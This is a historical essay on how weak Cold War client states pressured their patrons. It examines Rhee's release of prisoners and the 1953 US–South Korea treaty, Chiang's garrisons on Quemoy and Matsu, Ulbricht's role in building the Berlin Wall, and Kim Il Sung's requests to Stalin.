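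*The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey, 2020) examined every autocratic client regime from 1946 to 2010 and found that sponsorship by the United States, Britain or France was not associated with regime survival, while Soviet sponsorship lowered the risk of collapse. If the Western patrons had felt compelled to rescue failing clients, one might expect those clients to have lasted longer than other regimes. Casey attributes the difference to the Soviet Union imposing effective measures against military coups on its clients, which the Western powers did not do, leaving their clients vulnerable to their own officers. The results for Western clients cast doubt on the assumption that aid props up certain autocrats, which Casey described as common in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), an interview about his later book on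 the subject.

Western aid may have had an effect despite the missing association, since patrons may send the most help to the regimes in greatest danger, which would hide any benefit. Casey's result is also consistent with the evidence that weak clients can extract aid, because a regime may receive a great deal of it and still fall to a coup. But the result suggests that the aid a client extracts through weakness is a poor measure of what its ruler has gained. South Vietnam's governments got more American help as they grew weaker, and several of them lasted only months.

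The Soviet comparison also suggests that a client does not always gain by escaping its patron's demands. Soviet clients had to accept interference in their armed forces, which made them safer. The American demands on Diem would not have protected him in the same way. A single chain of command might have helped his army fight the Viet Cong, but it would also have made a coup easier. He had good reason to refuse, although his generals overthrew him anyway.

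## How did South Korea and Taiwan turn the risk of war into American commitments?

In 1953 Syngman Rhee, the president of South Korea, could threaten to prolong a war that the United States had decided to end, whereas Diem could only warn Washington that he might lose one. Rhee's soldiers fought beside American troops in the United Nations Command, the US-led force that had defended South Korea since the North invaded in 1950. By that spring the command was close to an armistice with the Chinese and North Koreans that would leave Korea divided and Chinese troops in the North.

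Rhee wanted to reunify Korea by force and feared what would happen when the fighting stopped. In the US Army's official history, *Truce Tent and Fighting Front* (chapter "Leader of the Opposition," available on Korean War Online), Hermes explains that South Korea relied on the United States for its army and economy but had no guarantee of what American policy would be after the war. Its bargaining power would also shrink once the two sides signed the armistice.

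### The treaty offer of May 1953

Suhrke's *Gratuity or Tyranny* (1973) notes that before 1950 Rhee's talk of marching north made the Americans reluctant to arm him, and they planned a South Korean army of only 65,000 men. At that time Washington could reduce its risk by giving him less. In 1953 several American divisions were at the front alongside his, so a South Korean unit that attacked alone or left the line would expose the Americans next to it.

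In April crowds of 50,000 protested against the armistice in Seoul and Pusan. On the 24th Rhee's ambassador told the State Department that Rhee was preparing to withdraw his forces from the UN Command if it agreed to let Chinese troops stay in Korea. General Mark Clark, who led the command, flew to see Rhee and concluded that he was bluffing. On 30 April Rhee set out his conditions for UN troops to leave Korea at the same time as the Chinese. He wanted a defence treaty, immediate American help against any Soviet attack, a continued naval blockade and larger South Korean forces. These terms suggest that he expected to need protection, and Hermes reads them as a sign that he was ready to bargain.

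On 14 April, one of Clark's generals had suggested a treaty to keep Rhee from doing something rash. Clark at first opposed offering one under pressure, but by the middle of May he saw no reason to wait. Eisenhower disagreed, partly because a separate treaty would weaken the UN character of the war effort. So when Clark and the American ambassador, Ellis Briggs, showed Rhee the final armistice terms on 25 May, they could promise him aid but no treaty, and Rhee declared the terms unacceptable.

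The Americans had meanwhile prepared for a break. On 4 May, the US Eighth Army's commander, Maxwell Taylor, listed in *Outline Plan Everready* (Taylor, 1953) what the army might do if it lost control of South Korea's forces. The plan covered three cases, in which South Korean troops ignored orders, acted on their own or turned on the UN forces. The Americans could cut off fuel and ammunition to disobedient units, ground the South Korean air force, replace commanders and seize the telephones and railways. The last steps were to take "dissident military and civil leaders" into custody and proclaim a military government in the name of the United Nations.

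The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records a 29 May meeting at which State Department officials and the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the plan. Clark had cabled a list of things Rhee might do, beginning with the release of North Korean prisoners. General J. Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, saw three choices: offer a treaty, take over the South Korean government or pull out of Korea. He preferred taking Rhee into custody and thought a treaty would be an "open admission on our part that Rhee has the whip hand". Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, asked whether a takeover would make the Americans the aggressors. An admiral thought a treaty might well be worth giving if the alternative was a military disaster. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department pointed out that they need only promise to negotiate one, which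 would leave them some leverage over Rhee.

Eisenhower "promptly" approved the treaty offer the next morning, according to *Memorandum for the Record* (Eddleman, 1953). The cabinet secretaries had already rejected a UN military government, although a telegram from Collins (1953) left Clark free to take whatever other steps he needed to protect his forces. In return for the treaty, Collins's instructions required Rhee to stop agitating against the armistice, cooperate in carrying it out and leave his forces under the UN Command until both governments agreed otherwise.

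The shift towards a treaty is strong evidence of leverage. Robertson told the meeting on 29 May that Eisenhower had decided against a treaty only the week before. Nothing had changed except the officials' estimate of the trouble Rhee could cause, which Johnson suggested the president had not fully understood earlier. Suhrke notes that the idea of a treaty came from American commanders, but this does not weaken the case, because the general who first proposed it had the same fear. The aid Rhee received is weaker evidence, because Eisenhower had commissioned a study of the South Korean economy in April and approved a South Korean army of twenty divisions, about 655,000 men, on 14 May. Clark had argued that a bigger army would let American divisions go home.

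### The prisoners

Clark delayed offering the treaty. In a telegram of 30 May 1953, he predicted that Rhee would make threats before acting, and on 5 June Collins agreed that Clark should hold the offer back until it would win the most cooperation. Eisenhower's *Letter to President Syngman Rhee of Korea*, which Clark delivered on 7 June, then promised a treaty after the armistice. Rhee replied on 17 June that he could not accept one if it meant consenting to the truce.

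A dispute over prisoners had held up the armistice for more than a year. Tens of thousands of captured North Koreans and Chinese did not want to go home, and the two sides had agreed to put them in the custody of neutral countries while Communist representatives tried to persuade them to return. Rhee objected to foreign guards, especially Indians, and to Communist representatives on South Korean soil. In May he had asked Clark whether South Korean guards might free the Koreans who refused to return. Clark reminded him that the guards were under the UN Command. Rhee then gave a trusted general, Won Yong Duk, control of the military police and put the guards under him, outside the army's chain of command.

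In the early hours of 18 June, about 25,000 prisoners left four camps while their guards did little to stop them. The number of Koreans in custody who refused to go home fell from 35,400 to 8,600 by the end of the month, as nearly 27,000 escaped. Another 61 died in the attempts. According to a State Department editorial note, staff officers at the truce talks had just agreed on every paragraph of the armistice on the day of the first breakout. The Communist delegates suspended the work and soon asked whether the UN Command could control the South Korean government.

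Clark said he was "profoundly shocked" when Rhee freed the prisoners, but three weeks earlier he had warned Washington that Rhee might do so and that he could do little to stop it. *Complacency or Complicity*, an article based on the UN Command's prison camp records, disputes the command's claim that it was surprised and betrayed. Clark himself had urged the Joint Chiefs to insist on freeing these prisoners when the armistice took effect, and the year before, the Truman administration had released 27,000 others by reclassifying them as civilians. So although Rhee defied the Americans over the armistice, many of them would have liked to free the prisoners too.

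The same officials met again the next day, according to the State Department's minutes. General John Hull described the choice as giving in to Rhee, getting out of Korea or breaking him. That morning, congressional leaders had ruled out both deposing Rhee and any fighting between American and South Korean troops. Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that if the United States was unwilling to withdraw, "then we have no maneuverability". Several of the officers were ready to leave, but Robertson said the president was not. Eisenhower had no alternative to a deal that he was willing to use, and Rhee seems to have known it. The Americans were also no longer confident of finding a Korean who could replace Rhee. On the night before the breakout, their camp commanders had wrongly reported that the Korean guards would obey them.

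Briggs cabled from Korea on 20 June that Washington must be ready to remove Rhee or else "let Rhee win ball game". He added that it would be ruinous to hint at extreme measures without being able to carry them out.

### What Robertson and Rhee agreed

Eisenhower sent Robertson to Seoul. On the way, Robertson met Clark, Collins and Briggs in Tokyo. According to Clark's report (1953), they all agreed that if Rhee would not yield, Robertson should have authority to tell him that UN forces would leave Korea. They thought the threat might change Rhee's mind if he believed it. Clark also thought that South Korea's army would consider replacing its government only if it was convinced the Americans were leaving.

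Rhee had already given Clark a list of conditions, which Clark forwarded on 22 June 1953. Comparing that list with the outcome shows how much Rhee gave up.

| Rhee's demand in June 1953 | What he got |
|---|---|
| A defence treaty before the armistice | A promise of one, and a signed treaty on 1 October, two months after the armistice |
| A return to war, with American air and naval support, if a peace conference failed to reunify Korea within 90 days | A conditional American promise to walk out of the conference with him |
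| Automatic American help if South Korea was attacked, "even at risk of World War" | A treaty under which each side would act by its own constitutional processes |
| No foreign guards for prisoners in South Korea | The transfer of the remaining prisoners to the demilitarised zone, where Indian troops guarded them |
| Arms and economic aid | Support for about twenty divisions, and economic aid |

Robertson's aide-mémoire of 27 June (1953) put the American terms in writing and repeated the three conditions of 30 May almost exactly. By 1 July Rhee (1953) had dropped his demand that the Chinese leave before the armistice, but he still wanted the United States to promise to resume fighting if the peace conference failed. He gave up this demand too in his letter of 9 July 1953, which asked only for moral and material support for an effort by his own army. He said of the truce that "we shall not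 obstruct it", provided that nothing done under it threatened South Korea's survival.

The Americans had wanted more than that. Robertson complained that Rhee had left his forces under the UN Command only by implication. But in a telegram the same day, Robertson reported that Clark considered even a limited promise "worth a million dollars". Clark thought South Korea would find it very hard to start fighting again alone after a few months of truce. Robertson believed Rhee was not bluffing and was capable of irrational and damaging action. The Americans may also have been putting pressure on Rhee through his own military, because he complained to Robertson that they were trying to turn his officers and troops against him.

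As late as 22 July, Briggs reported that Rhee's foreign minister was telling journalists his government might drop the promise. The government kept it, and the armistice took effect on 27 July, more than five weeks after the staff officers had finished the text. During those weeks the Chinese launched a large offensive that hit mainly South Korean divisions. On the day of the armistice, Briggs told Rhee that Eisenhower had approved $200 million for reconstruction, according to a Wilson Center record of their meeting.

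The alliance did not end the quarrel between Rhee and Washington. In his August 1954 *Letter, Syngman Rhee to General James A. Van Fleet*, Rhee complained about the American commitment and described his own plan for military action. The National Security Council approved new contingency plans in case he attacked the North, according to the U.S. State Department's *Scope of the Coverage*, an introduction to its published records. In *Inclusion of the Republic of Korea in the US Defense Perimeter*, Yungblud and Sadakov (2021) describe more conflict in the relationship in 1953 and 1954 than before.

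The two governments settled the matter in November 1954 with an Agreed Minute, a written understanding attached to the alliance. South Korea agreed to keep its forces under the UN Command's operational control for as long as the command was responsible for defending the country. The United States promised about $700 million in military and economic aid for the next year. The treaty entered into force on the same day, so Rhee got his guarantee only once he had given up the freedom to march north.

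### Did sabotage work?

Park's *The Influence of Small States upon the Superpowers* (1975) sorted South Korea's wartime methods into five groups and found moral suasion the most effective. Public calls for assistance and for cooperation against the common enemy were also effective. Policy proposals designed to gain a bargaining advantage, and refusal to cooperate, were the least effective. These findings cast doubt on the idea, which the dates alone might suggest, that Rhee won a treaty in October because he freed the prisoners in June.

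Park thought Rhee released the prisoners mainly to break up the truce talks, but Rhee failed to do so. The release did not win the treaty either, because Eisenhower had approved the offer on 30 May and put it in writing before the prisoners were released. It did free the prisoners, and it may also have helped to keep Indian troops out of South Korea, since the Americans were still asking on 27 June for the Chinese prisoners to go into neutral custody on a South Korean island. Its consequences included five more weeks of war.

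But Park's ranking undervalues the threat of refusal. On 29 May American officials talked almost entirely about what Rhee might do to them, and nobody in the minutes argued that South Korea deserved a treaty. Rhee's threats won him the treaty offer, and he gained much less by carrying one of them out, as Schelling would expect of a successful threat.

Moral suasion may explain why Rhee could safely make such threats. Eisenhower had publicly declared that sending prisoners back against their will would violate American principles, so he could hardly let his soldiers shoot prisoners fleeing Communism. Congressional leaders refused to consider deposing an ally for whom Americans had fought for three years. Rhee's standing as an anti-Communist ruled out Everready's harshest measures, though it did not make Washington want a treaty with him.

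### Chiang's islands

After losing mainland China in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek governed from Taiwan, but his troops still held small islands close to the mainland coast, chiefly Quemoy and Matsu. He talked constantly of retaking the mainland, which Washington sometimes found useful. Suhrke points out that the Eisenhower administration deliberately played up his threats in 1953 to push China towards an armistice in Korea. At such moments the threats gave Chiang no leverage, because he was doing what his patron wanted.

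The Chinese Communists began shelling Quemoy in September 1954. Chiang had been asking for a defence treaty, and the Americans now had a reason to give him one, because they hoped the United Nations would arrange a ceasefire around the islands and needed him not to obstruct it. The two governments signed in December. The treaty covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores and could be extended to other territory by later agreement. In an initially unpublished exchange of notes, Chiang agreed to use force from the territory he held only by joint agreement, except in emergency self-defence. He also agreed not to weaken Taiwan's defence by moving too many jointly equipped forces off the island.

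In January 1955 Communist troops captured one of the smaller islands. Congress passed the Formosa Resolution by 410 votes to 3 in the House and 85 to 3 in the Senate, authorising Eisenhower to defend Taiwan, the Pescadores and unnamed "related positions". Chiang then gave up the Tachen islands, farther north, after Eisenhower privately assured him that the United States would help defend Quemoy and Matsu.

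By April Eisenhower regretted the January promise. He sent Robertson, who had dealt with Rhee, and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to persuade Chiang to evacuate both island groups. In return, the US Navy would blockade a long stretch of the Chinese coast. They also had to tell Chiang that the promise no longer held. Chiang refused to withdraw. The United States had just taken back one promise, so he had little reason to trust another, and giving up more territory would have undermined his claim to be China's rightful ruler.

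Chiang could easily refuse to withdraw, since he only had to leave his soldiers where they were. The notes gave Washington a say if he attacked, but no easy way to make him retreat. He kept strengthening the garrisons, and by 1958 about a third of his army was on Quemoy and Matsu. The islands themselves mattered little to Taiwan's defence, but losing that many soldiers would have seriously weakened it. By stationing so many troops there, Chiang had made the loss of the islands unacceptable to the Americans, whatever they thought of his reasons.

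China resumed heavy shelling on 23 August 1958 and tried to cut the islands off. According to The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025), the United States had kept its commitment vague so that Chiang could not start a war on its behalf, but this helped little when the crisis came. American commanders concluded that they could not defeat China with conventional weapons. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, resisted using nuclear weapons early but accepted that their use was likely if China did not back down. Dulles doubted the islands' strategic value but worried about what their loss would encourage.

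The most detailed account of the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis is a secret history that Morton Halperin wrote in 1966 for the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, published its censored passages in 2021. According to Halperin, General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed starting with small nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields. If China kept fighting, Twining saw no alternative to striking as far north as Shanghai. He expected the Soviet Union to retaliate with nuclear weapons against Taiwan and possibly Okinawa, and thought the United States would have to accept this if its policy was to hold the offshore islands. Eisenhower ordered his commanders to rely on conventional weapons at first. American warships escorted Chiang's supply ships to within three miles of Quemoy, and Chiang's pilots received new air-to-air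 missiles. The blockade failed, and China announced a ceasefire in early October.

Dulles flew to Taipei later that month to seek concessions from Chiang. In their joint communiqué of 23 October, Chiang declared that he would rely principally on political ideas, not force, to free the mainland. The Americans acknowledged that, under existing conditions, the defence of Quemoy and Matsu was closely related to the defence of Taiwan. Chiang agreed to a modest cut in the garrisons but kept the islands.

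### Were the treaties a leash?

The political scientist Victor Cha explains both treaties from the American side. In *Powerplay* (2009), he asks why the United States made separate alliances in Asia when it had built a single large one, NATO, in Europe. He answers that it wanted maximum control over "rogue allies", anti-Communist dictators who might drag it into wars they started to strengthen themselves at home. He calls an unequal alliance built for that purpose a "powerplay".

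In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Powerplay* (2016), Cha argues that a patron that fears being pulled into a client's war would normally keep its distance. But American leaders thought they would have to rescue Rhee or Chiang anyway, because they believed that if one small Asian country fell to Communism, others would follow. So they moved closer, made each leader dependent on American aid and adjusted the supply whenever he looked likely to act on his own. They could do this better one to one than in a group, which is why Washington showed little interest when Rhee, Chiang and the Philippine president proposed an Asian NATO. In one of Cha's archival examples, Eisenhower held back a shipment of planes until Chiang promised to stop paying guerrillas in Burma who raided China. Cha concedes that such efforts did not always succeed.

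Suhrke notes that the United States attached limiting clauses to its treaties with South Korea and Taiwan that it did not put in its pacts with the Philippines or with Australia and New Zealand. Under the Senate's condition on the South Korean treaty, the United States would help only against an outside attack on territory it recognised as lawfully under South Korean control, so Rhee could not march north and then claim protection for what he had taken. The Agreed Minute and the notes of December 1954 imposed similar restraints. Washington asked for these restraints from the two clients that seemed ready to start a war.

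Cha's account fits the events of 1953 less well if it means that Washington wanted the South Korean alliance as a means of control from the start. The United States left South Korea out of the Pacific treaties it signed in 1951. Eisenhower turned down a treaty again in May 1953, and Collins, the army's most senior officer, thought signing one would hand control to Rhee. The Americans agreed to a commitment they had not wanted because Rhee threatened the armistice, and only then wrote the conditions that made the treaty a means of restraining him. If Rhee had been more obedient in 1953, he might have waited longer for a treaty or never got one.

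The thesis is therefore largely compatible with the claim that Rhee and Chiang had leverage, and it explains what happened to that leverage afterwards. Rhee traded away his freedom to move his army, which had made him dangerous, and for the rest of his presidency he talked of marching north without doing so. Cha's theory explains Chiang less well. Chiang mostly kept his promise not to attack without American agreement, and he never launched a large invasion of the mainland. But the American officials who drafted his treaty had planned for a client that might advance. They left him free to keep a growing share of his army on exposed islands, and that brought the United States closer to nuclear war in 1958 than any attack he launched.

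## Did junior allies such as East Germany drive the Cold War?

Rhee and Chiang each drew the United States into a commitment it had not planned to make. If enough small allies on both sides did the same, they may have shaped the Cold War as a whole. The political scientist Tony Smith argued this in "New Bottles for New Wine" (*Diplomatic History*, 2000). He called his approach "pericentric" because it looks for causes on the periphery as well as in Washington and Moscow. Smith accepted that junior allies sometimes tried to calm or end the superpower rivalry, but he held that they also did much to spread, intensify and prolong it.

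Few historians would deny that small allies sometimes influenced the superpowers. The harder question is whether a client caused a policy that its patron would not otherwise have adopted, or only affected the policy's timing and form. A patron has probably yielded to a client if it refuses a request and later grants it, though its own circumstances have changed little. It probably hasn't yielded if it had its own reasons to act, waited until the timing suited it, or left out what the client wanted most.

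Any assessment of a client's influence has to include the requests its patron refused. A historian who follows one persistent client until it succeeds will tend to credit persistence, even if the patron refused for years and finally agreed for its own reasons.

East Germany is the best-documented test because its archives and many of Moscow's opened soon after the Cold War ended. Its leader, Walter Ulbricht, depended on Soviet troops and supplies, yet some historians believe he pushed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, into building the Berlin Wall. In the Wilson Center's *Senior CWIHP Scholar Hope Harrison Publishes Op-Ed in German weekly Die Welt* (2004), the American historian Hope Harrison recalls that Egon Krenz, who briefly led East Germany in 1989, blamed the Soviets at his trial over killings at the Wall, though she thought the history was more complicated.

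### The ultimatum of 1958

In 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided Berlin among themselves. The city lay about 100 miles inside what became East Germany, so the Western garrisons relied on road, rail, water and air routes across its territory. On 27 November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to start negotiating a German peace treaty and turning West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". Otherwise he would hand control of the access routes to Ulbricht's East German government, which the West did not recognise.

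Harrison has made the strongest case for Ulbricht's influence, but she does not credit him with Khrushchev's 1958 Berlin ultimatum. Her *Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'* (1993) traces the East German diplomatic note that opened the campaign that September to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, which had sent the note's contents to Ulbricht's officials two weeks earlier. Ulbricht lobbied for a tougher line towards the West, but Harrison found no significant evidence that he pushed Moscow into anything against its will. His government may not even have known beforehand about the speech of 10 November in which Khrushchev first announced his plan to transfer Soviet functions in Berlin to East Germany. Two days later, the East German prime minister could not tell reporters when the transfer might happen, or whether it was likely.

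Khrushchev had his own reasons for starting the Berlin crisis. According to the Russian historian Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, he feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and use its growing wealth to absorb East Germany. The crisis over Quemoy and Matsu in autumn 1958 probably influenced him too. Dulles had compared the American commitment to the islands with the one to West Berlin, and Zubok thinks Khrushchev concluded that if Washington could live with two Chinas, it might accept two Germanys under similar pressure.

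Zubok calls the ultimatum "ninety percent improvisation". Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, did not prepare drafts of the threatened treaty until Christmas Eve. Khrushchev seems to have wanted talks with the Americans more than he wanted the treaty. Soon after the ultimatum, a KGB officer in Washington passed a note to Vice-President Nixon assuring him there would be no war over Berlin. Khrushchev relaxed the deadline in March 1959 and visited Eisenhower at Camp David in September.

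Harrison says that Khrushchev saw West Berlin more as a lever and Ulbricht more as a prize. Khrushchev wanted to use the city's vulnerability to make the West accept East Germany's existence, so he needed to keep the threat in reserve. Ulbricht wanted the city itself. As long as Khrushchev hoped to negotiate, any move Ulbricht made against West Berlin could spoil Khrushchev's plans.

### Refugees and passport checks

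East Germany was meanwhile losing its people. A passport law of December 1957 reduced departures, but it sent most of those who still left through Berlin, where they could cross into the Western sectors and fly to West Germany. The share of refugees who took this route rose from 60 per cent in 1957 to well over 90 per cent by the end of 1958. The Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Pervukhin, reported in 1959 that more than 300,000 people crossed between the two halves of the city every day, so the police could hardly pick out those who did not mean to return.

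Doctors, engineers, scholars and other educated people were leaving East Germany in growing numbers. Yuri Andropov, who handled relations with other ruling communist parties, wrote in August 1958 that the number of such refugees had risen by half since the year before. Ulbricht's officials blamed West Germany's higher living standards, but Andropov said the refugees themselves gave mainly political reasons.

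Ulbricht made the losses worse by forcing farmers into collectives in 1959 and 1960, which led many of them to flee. Harrison reports a Western intelligence official's claim that the ruling party was encouraging people to leave to build a case for closing the border. She does not confirm it, and one official's claim is weak evidence for such a risky plan. As with Diem, it is hard to tell how much of the weakness was deliberate. Ulbricht had wanted to build socialism quickly since the early 1950s, and he would probably have collectivised the farms even if no one had been able to leave.

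Khrushchev had to treat the exodus from East Germany as his own problem, because he believed that if communism failed there, people would see it as a failure of the Soviet system too. He also had a personal stake, having attacked his rivals Lavrenty Beria and Georgy Malenkov in 1953 for "betraying socialism" there. Zubok thinks this tied Khrushchev's political fortunes to Ulbricht's. Since Khrushchev approved of collective farms, he was in a poor position to tell Ulbricht to stop creating them.

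In May 1960 Khrushchev broke up a summit in Paris after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Ulbricht might have expected him to sign the separate treaty at last, but Khrushchev stopped in East Berlin on his way home and said publicly that it was worth waiting a little longer.

Harrison writes that the East Germans increasingly tried to carry out Khrushchev's threats themselves. That January they prepared a protest to the Western powers without consulting Moscow, and showed it to the Soviet embassy only on the day they planned to send it. In September their guards demanded identification from Walter Dowling, the American ambassador to West Germany, as he entered East Berlin. Selyaninov, a Soviet diplomat, was so alarmed that he called on the East German ambassador in Moscow twice in four days. Soviet diplomats often went to West Berlin without showing papers, and he feared losing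 that freedom.

East Germany was too weak to defy the Soviet Union openly, but its border guards could start a quarrel with the Americans in which Khrushchev would be embarrassed to side against his ally. Ulbricht defended the guards' checks on Americans entering East Berlin in a letter to Khrushchev, writing that anyone could buy diplomatic licence plates in West Berlin shops and that the Americans insisted on unchecked entry only to show that they did not recognise his state. In October a Soviet diplomat learned that the East Germans were considering ending free movement across the city and urged Moscow to take the matter up with them.

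### The bargain of November 1960

Khrushchev met Ulbricht in Moscow on 30 November. They agreed to seek a general settlement with the West first and, failing that, an interim agreement on West Berlin lasting up to two years. If both failed, the Soviet Union would sign a separate treaty with East Germany by the end of 1961. In return, Ulbricht would leave the Berlin border alone while Khrushchev negotiated with the incoming Kennedy administration.

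Most of the meeting was about money. Ulbricht feared that West Germany would respond to a separate treaty with a trade embargo, which his economy could not survive. When Khrushchev said they would have to sign in 1961, Ulbricht first answered "nyet". He agreed after Khrushchev promised to provide whatever East Germany needed to survive. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet planning chief, warned that the requests included about $500 million in hard currency. Khrushchev refused to provide 68 tons of gold but promised to support the economy in most other ways.

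Harrison believes that at this meeting Khrushchev was rescuing a state he could not allow to collapse, while Zubok thinks he was also using the promise of money to restrain Ulbricht. Zubok suspects that Khrushchev offered to sign the treaty because he expected Ulbricht to decline. Both may be right. Ulbricht's weakness brought him aid, which embarrassed the Soviets who were paying for it. Andropov calculated in 1962 that Soviet loans to East Germany exceeded Western aid to West Germany per head. But Khrushchev also got a promise of restraint in return, whereas Kennedy got little more from Diem than words.

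Ulbricht pressed Khrushchev to act. In a fifteen-page letter on 18 January 1961, he pointed out that two years had passed since the ultimatum. He asked for a meeting of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance, and for a settlement before West Germany's elections in September. He also asked for more aid, saying that his economy would be healthier if he had received what the Americans gave West Germany. That day an East German delegation arrived unannounced in Moscow on its way to China, which by then was quarrelling openly with the Soviet Union. Its leader said it would discuss only economics with the Chinese, but Harrison thinks the East Germans may have meant the trip to increase the pressure on Khrushchev.

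Khrushchev replied on 30 January that they needed to give Kennedy time to settle his position. When the Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow at the end of March, Ulbricht asked to put up barbed wire along the border in Berlin. They refused because closing the border would provoke the West and make communism look bad, but they let him prepare in secret. This account comes largely from Jan Sejna, a Czechoslovak official who later talked to Western intelligence. Harrison found no archival record of the meeting but thinks the story fits the other documents. If Sejna was right, Khrushchev rejected the border closure in March and approved it that summer.

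### From Vienna to 13 August

On 19 May, Pervukhin reported to Gromyko that the East Germans wanted to close "the door to the West" immediately. He complained that they were impatient and did not always consider the interests of the whole socialist camp. Khrushchev was about to meet Kennedy in Vienna, and a sealed border would have weakened his proposal for an open, neutral West Berlin.

The meeting on 3 and 4 June failed. Khrushchev wanted at least an interim agreement, but Kennedy thought any flexibility would cast doubt on the American commitment to West Berlin. Khrushchev gave Kennedy a new six-month deadline for a peace treaty. On 15 June a West German reporter asked Ulbricht whether a free city would mean a state border at the Brandenburg Gate, in the middle of Berlin. He replied that "nobody has the intention of building a wall", although she had not mentioned one.

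Ulbricht may have been telling the truth, since Khrushchev had not yet agreed to close the border. Yuli Kvitsinsky, then a young diplomat at the Soviet embassy, thought Ulbricht was repeating a remark of Khrushchev's to show that the two governments agreed. Harrison thinks it more likely that Ulbricht wanted to frighten people into leaving so that Khrushchev would have to act, but she found no document that settles the matter. Whatever he intended, the number of people arriving at West Berlin's reception centre rose sharply after the press conference. More than 100,000 East Germans fled in the first half of 1961, about 20,000 of them in June, and another 30,000 fled in July.

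On 25 July Kennedy announced a military build-up and made it clear the United States would fight for West Berlin. Khrushchev told a visiting American negotiator, John McCloy, that Kennedy would probably be the last American president if he started a war. But according to Zubok, the speech worried Khrushchev. He had assumed that the people who really governed the United States were rational and would compromise when he showed strength. Now he thought Kennedy was too weak to control them, and feared that a crisis might lead to war by accident.

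Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that he raised the subject of border control with Pervukhin and asked the commander of Soviet troops in Germany for a better map of Berlin. The commander's staff then worked out how to divide the city. Khrushchev wrote that Ulbricht "beamed with pleasure" when he heard the plan. Zubok believes that Khrushchev replaced Ulbricht's barbed wire with a concrete wall. Khrushchev kept the plan from most of his colleagues in the Soviet leadership.

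The Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow again from 3 to 5 August. Ulbricht demanded the separate treaty without delay and asked for 50,000 foreign workers to fill the gaps left by refugees. Khrushchev defended him against allies reluctant to pay. The surviving transcripts do not mention the Wall. In the early hours of Sunday 13 August, East German police and soldiers closed the border.

### How much of this was Ulbricht's doing?

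Harrison concludes that Khrushchev probably would not have built the Wall when he did if he had not felt forced by Ulbricht. Using Snyder's terms, she argues that Khrushchev's fear of losing East Germany allowed Ulbricht to entrap him in policies on Berlin that he would probably not have chosen. She later extended the argument in a book that, according to the Wilson Center's *Driving the Soviets up the Wall*, covers the periods after Stalin's death and after Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin as well as the Berlin crisis. A history on the CIA's website credits her research but goes further than her 1993 paper, calling the Wall "almost wholly an East German project, from beginning to end".

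Two German historians have again made Khrushchev the central figure in the Berlin crisis. In his 2006 book, Gerhard Wettig treats the crisis as Khrushchev's own campaign to drive the Western powers from West Berlin and weaken NATO. He sees Ulbricht as a dependent who could press for action but did not make the decisions. Matthias Uhl, who worked on Soviet military records, emphasises how much Moscow did to prepare its forces for the border closure and a possible Western response. He also published a record of a conversation on 1 August 1961 in which Khrushchev presented the idea of an iron ring around Berlin to Ulbricht as his own.

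Whether Ulbricht triggered the border closure depends partly on when Khrushchev decided on it. Zubok argues that Khrushchev made up his mind after Kennedy's speech, which would mean that the speech triggered the closure and Ulbricht's proposal was simply available. But Kvitsinsky remembered that Khrushchev agreed in early July, after Ulbricht had warned Pervukhin that East Germany would collapse if the border stayed open. That would make Ulbricht's warning the trigger. Kvitsinsky and Khrushchev were both writing long after the event. On 4 July Pervukhin was still advising Gromyko not to close the border at first, and in the middle of the month an official in Moscow told the East Germans that Soviet thinking on the practical problems was unsettled. This suggests that the Soviet government had not yet decided, but Khrushchev was secretive, so he may have decided without either Pervukhin or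 the official knowing.

The records therefore support a limited version of Harrison's claim. Khrushchev began the crisis for his own reasons and on his own timetable. But Ulbricht proposed closing the border while Khrushchev opposed it, and Ulbricht's policies helped make the refugee losses unbearable. He thus had a large effect on the form of the outcome and probably some effect on its date. The losses would have alarmed any Soviet leader who wanted to keep East Germany, however, even without pressure from Ulbricht.

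Khrushchev also withheld what Ulbricht wanted most, a treaty that would give him control of the routes to West Berlin and perhaps, in time, the city. Western observers expected Khrushchev to announce the treaty at the Soviet party congress in October 1961, but he never signed it. Zubok attributes this partly to Khrushchev's new fear of brinkmanship and partly to his break with the Chinese at the same congress, after which he no longer worried about looking timid to them. Harrison found that the Chinese themselves had been nervous about the treaty deadline, which they thought might lead to a great war.

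The Wall also weakened Ulbricht's best argument, because once people could no longer leave, East Germany was in less danger of collapse and Khrushchev had less reason to give way. In May 1962 Ulbricht told the Soviet ambassador, Pervukhin, that he would not feel responsible for what happened if tension at the Wall increased. The Soviet leadership instructed Pervukhin to warn Ulbricht that he must clear any action over West Berlin with Moscow. Ulbricht wrote to Khrushchev to explain himself and accused Pervukhin of distorting his words.

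The Berlin crisis supports Smith's thesis less than Ulbricht's stubbornness might suggest. His border checks intensified the crisis, but closing the border, the change he most clearly helped bring about, calmed it. West Berlin stayed in Western hands, and Khrushchev let his second deadline pass, much as he had the first.

### Kim Il Sung and Stalin

Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, proposed the invasion of South Korea and had to persuade Stalin to support it. In March 1949 he went to Moscow and asked Stalin for permission to unify Korea by force. Using Soviet records, the historian Kathryn Weathersby shows that Stalin refused because North Korea's army was not strong enough, American troops were still in the South, and the Soviet Union had agreed with the United States on the dividing line. In September the Soviet leadership turned down another request, which included a plan for a smaller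 attack near the border.

Kim tried again in January 1950. At a reception in Pyongyang he told Soviet diplomats that he could not sleep for thinking about unification. He asked to see Stalin and said that if he couldn't, he would try to see Mao Zedong, the leader of China's new communist government. On 30 January Stalin sent word that he was ready to help. Kim and Stalin worked out the details in Moscow in April, and Stalin made his approval conditional on Mao's. North Korea invaded on 25 June.

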